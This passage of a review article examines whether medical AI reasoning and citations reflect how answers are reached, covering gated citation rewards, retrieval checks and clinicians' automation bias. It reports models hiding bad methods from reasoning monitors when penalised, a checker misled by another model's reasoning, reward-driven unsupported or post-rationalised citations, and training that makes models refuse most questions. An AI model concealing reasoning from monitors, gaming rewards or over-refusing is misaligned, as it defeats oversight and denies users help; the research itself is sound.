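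The same models did no better with step-by-step reasoning than when they answered directly. This suggests that they didn't need the reasoning for these questions and so may not have depended on it. Harder cases may differ. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), researchers edited one attribute in the stated reasoning of two medical models that read images, which changed 32.5% and 46.0% of the answers that had been correct. Edits had more effect in the model's own reasoning than as a claim in a new prompt, by 39.8 points for one model and 4.9 for the other. So written reasoning sometimes affects the answer, and developers have to measure whether it does for each model.

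Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal processing, and recommends extending the deletion tests to free-text diagnosis.

### Penalising what the model writes

Penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals a bad method, such as following a hint instead of working out the answer, may not stop it from using that method, because it could avoid the penalty by leaving the method out of its reasoning.

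Google says it avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, because it wants to keep using that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. The statement comes from its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also urges other companies to keep their models' reasoning transparent. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes the opposite approach, in which a model is trained to admit what influenced its answers.

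Training a clinical model to write rationales that look properly based on guidelines could cause the same problem as penalising bad reasoning. The rationales would look better, but a doctor's passing remark might influence the answer as much as before.

### When the right passage is in the prompt

Retrieval gives a model better material to reason from, but doesn't ensure that it reasons well. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested 20 models on Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress that has a detailed manual. They wrote 33 questions and asked each one with only the right passages, with those passages and distracting ones, and with only misleading passages. The models still made errors when they had the right passages.

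Most models got every multiple-choice question right, but none scored above 90% on the yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% and GPT-4o 70%. There were at most ten of these questions, so one answer could change a score by ten points. A psychologist and a psychiatrist reviewed the answers and found that no model got every reasoning question right. For example, many models accepted that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The therapist usually gives no specific feedback, but may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible. The reviewers considered this a grey area, so some of the errors are debatable.

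Another model judged whether the retrieved passages supported each rationale. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had one of the highest support scores, 0.88 out of 1, yet answered only 22% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The judge may have scored only its open-ended answers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a guideline can support a rationale that doesn't lead to the right answer.

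Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, suggest why more text may not be enough. They gave six models statements about patients and clinical trials, without retrieval, and separately checked whether the models knew the relevant facts. The models averaged 91.8% on the facts and 25% on the reasoning. One task describes a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, that is contraindicated for her. The model has to judge a statement that she can expect better blood sugar and long-term kidney protection. The models averaged 4% on tasks of this type.

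That figure probably exaggerates the weakness. A contraindicated drug may still lower blood sugar, so one could dispute that the statement is simply false. There were also only ten examples of each type, and the models are old. But Jullien and colleagues describe a pattern that fits the patient with the mechanical valve. The models tended to check conditions in pairs instead of all together. A model could correctly reason that apixaban suits atrial fibrillation and that it suits moderate kidney disease, but never check it against the valve. Retrieving the sentence about the exclusion would help only if the model then applied it.

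Giving a model the correct answer doesn't guarantee a good rationale either. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gave models general-knowledge questions that require several facts, along with the correct answers, and asked them to explain why those answers were correct. The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions the model could answer correctly on its own. They left out key facts or included faulty or irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on one set of questions, but the gains were smaller and less consistent on another.

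This matters for any tool that chooses an answer and then writes a rationale. Such a rationale cannot be a faithful account of the decision, and it may also be a poor argument for the answer. Retrieved evidence seems to help more with the quality of the argument than with faithfulness, and none of these studies shows that it makes a rationale more faithful.

### A rationale as an argument to check

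A doctor may not need a rationale that accurately describes how the model reached its answer. If a colleague recommends warfarin and gives a sound argument, it hardly matters whether she worked it out on the spot or remembered the answer from a lecture. Similarly, if a model's rationale for warfarin cites the patient's mechanical valve and the US guideline, the doctor can check the valve in the record and the recommendation in the guideline. If both are correct, the argument justifies the prescription even if the model answered from memory.

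This is enough when the doctor is deciding about one patient, can check each premise, and knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the only flaw in an argument for apixaban based on recommendation 1.6.3 may be something it leaves out.

In *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), Wong and colleagues warn that grounding an answer in guidelines can produce reasoning that is defensible but not accurate. In their example, OpenEvidence failed to recognise a prescribing cascade, where doctors treat one drug's side effect with another drug. It followed guidelines and recommended a higher dose of the diuretic furosemide when it should have recommended a lower one.

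A doctor needs to know what produced a risk score to decide how much weight to give it, even if she can check the argument offered for it. A raised lactate and low blood pressure are reasons to worry about sepsis, but no doctor could work out from them that the risk is 40% and not 15%. A hospital that wants to predict how a tool will assess future patients also needs to know what produces the tool's scores, because a good argument about one patient reveals little about what will affect the output for others.

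A good rationale is also not enough when a doctor wants a second opinion. If she mentions that she is considering apixaban and the model agrees because she mentioned it, the agreement adds nothing to her own view. She can reduce this risk by asking the question without giving her opinion first.

The evidence so far on how well AI checkers assess arguments in practice is mixed. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a model that read the full reasoning trace, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. When it read only the response, it caught at most 32%. But Exame reports a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the reasoning. It is not known why the reasoning made the checker worse, but it may have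 justified the violations persuasively. A checker that compares each premise with the patient's record and the guideline should be harder to mislead than one that judges whether the text is convincing.

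## Training and checking models so that answers follow the evidence

Training can teach a model to cite sources that it didn't use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Suppose the program gives one point for the right drug and doesn't score anything else. For the patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical valve, a model gets the point if it finds the US sentence on mechanical valves and answers "warfarin" because of it. It also gets the point if it answers "warfarin" from memory and attaches whatever passage it retrieved. The second method may even score better over many questions, because misleading passages don't affect its answers.

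### MedAgent-R1

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how such a reward affects a medical model. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and let it search guidelines, drug labels, a knowledge graph and PubMed up to eight times per question. The model then wrote a list of claims with numbered citations, followed by its answer.

The model was first trained on 38,000 examples from larger models, selected for correct answers and adequately supported claims. Two versions were then trained from this supervised baseline, one with a reward for correct answers alone and the other with a "gated" reward that also depends on the citations. The table shows accuracy on four sets of exam questions and claim quality on 800 of those questions.

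| Version | Right answers | Claims with no citation or no support from it | Overlap with physicians' list of key evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% | 79.2 |

Rewarding a model only for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points but nearly doubled its share of unsupported claims. The same happened with a model twice the size, where the share rose from 15.2% to 30.5%. An overall quality score would have hidden the problem, because the average of five ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 even though the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

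GPT-5.5 judged support in these tests, but a different program did so during training, so the gated model can't simply have learned to produce claims that the test judge accepts. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of them. They found 29.9% of claims unsupported for the answer-only version and 5.2% for the gated one. These figures are oddly close to the automatic ones, given that the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected. Still, the gap between the two versions is too large to be explained by GPT-5.5's errors.

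Other studies agree that rewarding answers alone doesn't improve citations, but they differ on whether it makes them worse. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) reports that citation quality fell quickly under such a reward. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planted-phrase test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding right answers. Two of them cited the altered passage about as often as the original model. The third cited it significantly more often on one of four question sets (5.9% compared with 2.9%). The test could easily have missed changes of less than seven points, and it gave every model the same five passages, so it didn't cover the agents' own searches. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can leave more claims unsupported without becoming more likely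 to cite a planted phrase.

### The gated reward

With the weights that Chen and colleagues chose, the reward for one attempt is:

R = A × G + 0.2 × V + 0.5 × S − 0.1 × C

- A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- S measures citation support. A classifier estimates the probability that each claim's best cited source entails it. If every claim scores above 0.7, S is the average. If any claim falls short or has no citation, S is −0.5, so the model can't hide one invented claim among several good ones.
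- G is the gate. It is 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise, so a right answer from memory with a badly matched source earns no credit for being right.
- V is the share of searches that return relevant text, which discourages vague searches. A model that avoids searching altogether has nothing to cite, so S is −0.5.
- C is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. It discourages the model from piling up sources until one happens to match.

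One of their examples concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years ago. Both versions correctly recommend metformin with empagliflozin. The answer-only version searches once and makes three claims, but cites a source only for the first. The second claim is that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The true figure is 14%, and the 38% refers to cardiovascular deaths. The third claim, about kidney function, also has no citation. This attempt gets full marks if only the answer counts. If its one search counts as relevant, the gated reward is:

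R = 1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.1 × 1/8 = −0.06

The gated version searches three times, finds the trial and the drug label, and cites a source for each claim. If the classifier gives the claims probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 (invented numbers), S is 0.88 and the reward is:

R = 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.1 × 3/8 = 1.60

With the same citations and a wrong answer, the reward would be 0.60, still more than the first attempt received for a right answer. The formula therefore depends heavily on the classifier being accurate.

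The gate helped reduce unsupported claims. Without it, but with S still in the formula, 12.8% of claims lacked support. Doubling the weight on S made the model hedge and lowered accuracy by about a point. The full system takes about 8 seconds per question, compared with 4.5 seconds for ordinary retrieval with the same underlying model.

The classifier compares each claim with its source but doesn't see the patient's details, so it may reject a sound claim about the patient. GPT-5.5 was also stricter than the physicians about claims such as "an eGFR of 72 requires no dose adjustment" when the source gave only a lower limit for this measure of kidney function. When Zhang and colleagues search a guideline for missing support, they show the judge the question to identify the patient, but don't let it count as evidence. Doing the same with the classifier would prevent some of these wrong rejections.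 The classifier would also accept a general claim in favour of DOACs that cites recommendation 1.6.3, even in an answer about the patient with the valve. The answer key would still penalise "apixaban" for this patient during training, but there is no answer key in a clinic.

### Better use of sources or better matching

A model could earn the full gated reward without using its sources. For example, it could choose "warfarin" from memory, then search for "warfarin mechanical valve" and cite the sentence it finds. The answer would be correct, the search relevant and every claim supported, but training would only have made the model better at post-rationalisation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce that the cited evidence supports the answer, but not that the evidence influenced it.

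There is some evidence that the gated model depends on the text it retrieves. Replacing all the retrieved text with text from other questions lowered its accuracy by 16.6 points, to 58.5%. The answer-only version lost 5.2 points and scored 69.4%. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because the test used only 800 questions, yet its starting scores are identical to the averages on the full exam sets. The 10.9-point gap between the two final scores doesn't depend on those starting scores.

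The gated model clearly needs relevant text to do well, and there are two possible reasons. It may take its answers from the text, or it may generate an answer from memory and drop it when it finds no source that agrees, since training gave no credit for unsupported answers. The second explanation is plausible because, with no evidence, the answer-only version got 67.8% right and the gated version got 54.6%. Both started from the same baseline, so the gated version probably still encodes many answers that it no longer gives. This is also a practical drawback, because the gated model does much worse when the search fails.

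Changing the evidence would distinguish the two explanations better than removing it. Researchers could take questions that the gated model answers correctly without searching, then let it search. Before it writes its claims, they would edit the deciding fact in every retrieved passage so that all of them support a different but plausible answer. For the patient with the valve, the edited passages would recommend apixaban instead of warfarin. A model that takes its answers from the text should switch to apixaban and cite the edited sentence. A model that finds sources to match answers it remembers should stay with warfarin, and then search again or cite a passage that no longer supports it.

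Running this test on all three versions would show whether the gate changed how the model reaches its answers or only how well its citations match them. Chen and colleagues did not run it.

### Other training methods

A reward can also use the model's own probabilities instead of an entailment classifier. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score each citation as follows:

reward = log p(claim | cited sentences only) − log p(claim | all sentences except the cited ones)

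A citation scores well if the cited sentences are enough to produce the claim and the claim becomes unlikely without them. In the earlier invented example, removing the US sentence lowered the probability of "warfarin" to 0.30. If the probability is 0.85 with that sentence alone, citing it scores log 0.85 − log 0.30, or 1.04. The probability was 0.88 without the passage on blood tests. If it is 0.40 with that passage alone, citing the passage scores −0.79.

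On questions about long documents, choosing the best of up to ten candidate citations for each statement raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Also training the model on the reward raised it to 79.1. This reward comes closer than the gate to measuring causal use, but like other removal tests, it is weak when the model can produce the claim without the cited text. Using the reward also changes only the citations, not the claims, and the F1 score still measures support rather than causal use.

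Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their planted-phrase test as a penalty during training. They haven't tried it, and a model might learn only to ignore phrases at the end of a passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) describes training data with names swapped in the passages, so that a model has to follow the passage instead of its memory. But a model trained this way might also follow recommendation 1.6.3 when its memory is right about the valve.

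A model rewarded for supported sentences can raise its score by copying, because a sentence copied from a passage almost always counts as supported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for its share of supported sentences. The proportion of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected facts that the answers included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

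Their remedy credits only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. Across four models and five question sets, it typically cut the error rate of these sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. Chen and colleagues found only a small increase in copying in MedAgent-R1. Some copying may also be useful in a clinical tool, since a full quotation is more likely than a paraphrase to include any exclusions.

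Other researchers reward the steps that lead to the answer. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark each step against 15 yes-or-no criteria from evidence-based medicine, such as whether the step applied the evidence to the patient. A model with four billion parameters averaged 61.2% accuracy on seven medical tests when trained this way, compared with 56.5% when only its answers were rewarded. Its score for applying evidence to the patient, which the valve case requires, rose from 23% before training to only 41% afterward.

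*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a judging model to assess one agent trained on right answers, and found that it made proper use of the text it had just retrieved in only 56% to 69% of its reasoning steps. Directly rewarding proper use of the text improved this figure by about 14% and also raised accuracy. However, such a judge can assess only whether the agent's use of the text looks plausible.

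A separate citation reward may not be needed throughout training. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the average score on four benchmarks was about the same whether the reward was switched off halfway through training (61.2) or kept on (60.6).

### Selecting evidence before writing

Some systems choose the evidence first, then write the answer from it. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes one that answers questions about hospital notes. A model labels each sentence in the note as essential, supplementary or irrelevant, then turns the relevant sentences into an answer of at most 75 words, with citations. The writing step never receives the rejected sentences, so they can't influence the wording, but the model can still use what it learned in training.

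This method can lose information. If the first step keeps the recommendation on kidney disease but drops the sentence about mechanical valves, the second step can't recover the exclusion. The method also takes time because it needs several calls to a language model. For that reason, *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) concentrates on citations that a model writes along with its answer. Most models' citations were nearly perfect when one document contained the answer. When an answer depended on a chain of documents, even GPT-5.2 cited only 87% of the necessary ones on questions it got right. Answering a question about a patient with both a mechanical valve and kidney disease may require such a chain.

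*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes an approach in which the answer comes first and the evidence second. This approach has the same benefits and risks as query rewriting.

A simpler step is to show the model more of each source before it writes. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), this raised a small model's support score by 0.135, while its output grew from 1,439 to 1,674 tokens.

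### Checking and repairing after writing

Other systems write first and then check each claim. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a model splits a section into claims, a search finds five passages for each, and a classifier checks whether they support it. If fewer than 80% of the claims pass, which is the default threshold, the system searches again and rewrites the failed sentences, up to three times. A section can therefore pass with one in five of its claims unsupported, and those might include the choice of drug. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) partly addresses this by calculating a separate error rate for claims about safety-critical relations in a knowledge graph.

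Repair also removes content. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of handling the 3,014 claims, out of 7,926, that a checker had flagged.

| Treatment of flagged claims | Share of all claims kept |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 62.0% |
| Replace them with source text where possible, otherwise delete | 71.6% |
| Rewrite them where possible, otherwise replace or delete | 79.3% |

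Only 913 of the 1,686 new versions proposed by the rewriting model passed the final check. Some of the lost claims may have been true. Suppose the search finds recommendation 1.6.3 and the model correctly adds from memory that patients with mechanical valves should not take a DOAC. No retrieved passage supports this warning, so a strict checker would delete the most important sentence in the answer. The system should at least search again before it deletes a warning.

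*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* also tested repairs. All of them raised the support score but lowered citation recall, and none beat the unrepaired draft on a measure that combined support with coverage. Rewriting can also introduce new errors, as Masimov and colleagues showed in their experiment on heart guidelines.

Checking also takes time, especially if the system has to fetch the cited papers. *DeepSciVerify* took a median of 4.1 seconds to retrieve an abstract. Full texts took 12.5 seconds on average, and the slowest 5% took more than 56 seconds. A system can fetch papers in parallel, but the doctor still has to wait for the slowest one or read an answer that the system has only partly checked.

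### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer when its search finds too little evidence. Khan and Bhuyan told four models to reply "I don't know" if the five passages didn't contain the answer. Given the same questions and passages, the models refused between 26% and 42% of the questions in one set and between 33% and 52% in another. Whether a system refused therefore depended heavily on the model as well as the evidence. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting whether the passages support each answer as the system produces it, so that the system can switch to another method when they don't. Better predictions improved the performance of systems that relied on them.

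Training can make a model so cautious that it refuses most questions. When Pham and colleagues added a penalty for copying to their support reward, one model refused 80% of questions on average. The error rate of the sentences it wrote itself fell from 4.7% to 0.9%, but the number of such sentences that were supported also fell, from 2.2 to 1.2 per answer. Their own method reduced the same model's refusals from 4.9% to 0.2%. However, the model trained this way also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases a judging model preferred the original model's refusal.

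Weak retrieval is also hard to detect. Recommendation 1.6.3 could pass both a minimum search score and a support check, so neither would reliably make the system decline to answer for the patient with the mechanical valve. Requiring a passage on each of the patient's conditions would make it decline, but would also block many answers in which the extra condition makes no difference.

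## How far clinicians follow wrong AI advice

No training or checking method removes every wrong answer, so patients also depend on their doctor to notice the ones that remain. Most experiments on whether doctors do this used tools that showed only the advice, or the advice with a highlighted image, and no sources. They provide a baseline for studying tools that cite sources.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by prescribing apixaban to the patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical valve because a tool recommended it. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the tool didn't raise it. Suppose the tool correctly recommends warfarin but doesn't mention its interaction with an antibiotic the patient has just started. A doctor who would normally check for interactions might skip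 the check because she saw no warning.

In breast screening, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to flag the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at these cases, so some radiologists may never have examined the cancer properly.

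### Measuring reliance

Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool doesn't show whether they follow its advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study of mainly nurses, participants on average trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

Counting how often people agree with a tool isn't enough either, because a doctor who agrees with a right answer may have reached it alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then revise their answer if they wish. They leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because these reveal nothing about reliance. The remaining cases give two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance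 (RSR):

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

A low relative AI reliance (RAIR) means clinicians under-rely on the AI, and a low relative self-reliance (RSR) means they over-rely on it. In Chanda and colleagues' study of displayed sources, physicians kept their initially correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI's advice was wrong, an RSR of 65%.

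The next table uses invented numbers. Doctors judge 100 cases with two versions of a tool that give the same advice, but version B presents it more persuasively.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, version A | Right in the end, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
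| Total | 100 | 78 | 82 |

With version B, RAIR rises from 50% to 82% and RSR falls from 75% to 50%. Average accuracy goes up by four points, even though doctors now abandon a right answer six times instead of three. This can happen because the AI corrects doctors more often than it misleads them:

accuracy = 0.58 + 0.22 × RAIR + 0.12 × RSR

As an AI improves, RSR has less effect on average accuracy, so average accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether doctors can resist wrong advice. If, out of 100 cases, the AI were wrong in only two that doctors first got right, RSR could fall from 100% to zero while accuracy dropped by just two points.

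Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either of them alone. In the example, the doctors alone score 70% and the AI alone scores 80%. By this definition, reliance is appropriate with version B but not with version A, even though doctors using version B follow half of the wrong advice that could mislead them. The definition is less suitable for medicine than for tasks where every error does equal harm, because one of those errors could be prescribing a DOAC to a patient with a mechanical valve. Researchers should therefore report RAIR and RSR separately.

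The same trade-off appears in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only highlighted features. They also lowered RSR by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points compared with no explanation. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39%. RSR fell from 72% to 69%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

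Asking people to answer before they see the advice may make them look more independent than they are in ordinary use, since someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but the studies had no agreed measure, and 20 of them tested novices. Most of the clinical experiments below did not record a first answer, so they can only compare clinicians' accuracy under different kinds of advice.

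### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

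| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped somewhat when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital that introduced such a system might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists until the system made a mistake.

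The gap of about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists includes both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The researchers did not compare these results with radiologists' performance without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

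In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners (GPs) assessed skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with the diagnosis.

These rates apply only when the AI is wrong, which researchers make happen often in their studies. In ordinary screening, the benefits can outweigh the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The paper also concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

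### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested written advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

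Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The error-free group also put the right diagnosis first more often (90.5% compared with 76.1%).

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger.

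Wrong advice evidently still affected physicians after the training, but without an untrained group we can't tell whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell how flawed advice compares with no advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias towards machines. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might mislead a doctor just as much. Settling this would take a control arm in which physicians receive the same planted errors attributed to a human colleague, along with a group that receives error-free advice from that colleague. Researchers could then calculate:

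bias towards machines = loss from errors attributed to AI − loss from the same errors attributed to a colleague

If both losses were 14 points, the physicians would have shown no particular bias towards machines. If the loss from the colleague's errors were only 6 points, the belief that the advice came from an AI would account for the other 8.

The objection is sound, and it also applies to the mammography experiment, in which every suggestion supposedly came from an AI. The errors are just as harmful to patients either way, but the objection affects the choice of remedy, because warnings about AI would do little good if doctors believed a wrong referral letter just as readily. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested behavioural nudges. Even if doctors trust colleagues and machines equally, a tool's errors may do more damage,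 because the tool can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors.

### A false classification that physicians kept following

In the experiments so far, clinicians received no feedback that could have exposed the AI's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians such feedback in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

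The classification was wrong in both experiments, because the drug had the same effect in both groups of patients. In the first experiment the drug was moderately effective, and in the second it was useless.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
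| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness in "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, following the classification made it look right. Judging from the treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. But the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

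In the second experiment, 70% of patients were set to recover whatever the physician did, so there was no such false confirmation. Physicians left an average of about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, enough to see that most recovered without the drug. They still judged the drug moderately effective, and more effective in patients the AI had classified as highly sensitive.

Vinas and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. Physicians learn to follow established classification systems, and these participants knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. Following the classification at first may have been sensible. The final judgements of a useless drug are harder to defend, although people often overestimate such drugs when most patients recover anyway. The study had no group without a classification, so it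 can't show how much the AI added.

Two earlier experiments by the same team give some support to Zwaan and colleagues' objection. Members of the public followed a false classification in much the same way, even though the researchers hadn't explicitly said it came from an AI. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that description, because the participants also differed.

### What explanations did before citations

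Clinicians who can see why an AI gave its advice might notice when the reason is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw only the AI's ratings, and the rest also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

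*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, summarizes a study by researchers at the university. Clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy, even when the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

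A faithful explanation doesn't ensure that clinicians rely on a model appropriately. A heatmap like this can reveal a real fault in the model, but it protects the patient only if the clinician notices that the highlighted area is bone, realises that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and gives the rating less weight.

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. Each of the 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the area that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

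| Advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Local explanations clearly helped when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. Over all eight X-rays, these figures give an average accuracy of about 75.5% with local explanations and 70.5% with global ones. Despite the better average, physicians with local explanations were wrong more than three-quarters of the time when the AI was wrong.

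Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. They did not rate this advice as significantly more useful, so they may not have been aware of the effect. A quotation beneath a written answer might also lead clinicians to accept advice more quickly without making errors easier to spot.

Other results are more favourable. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looking for lung lesions had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy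 from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations can help with some images, but there is little evidence that they reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice.

### Under-reliance and experience

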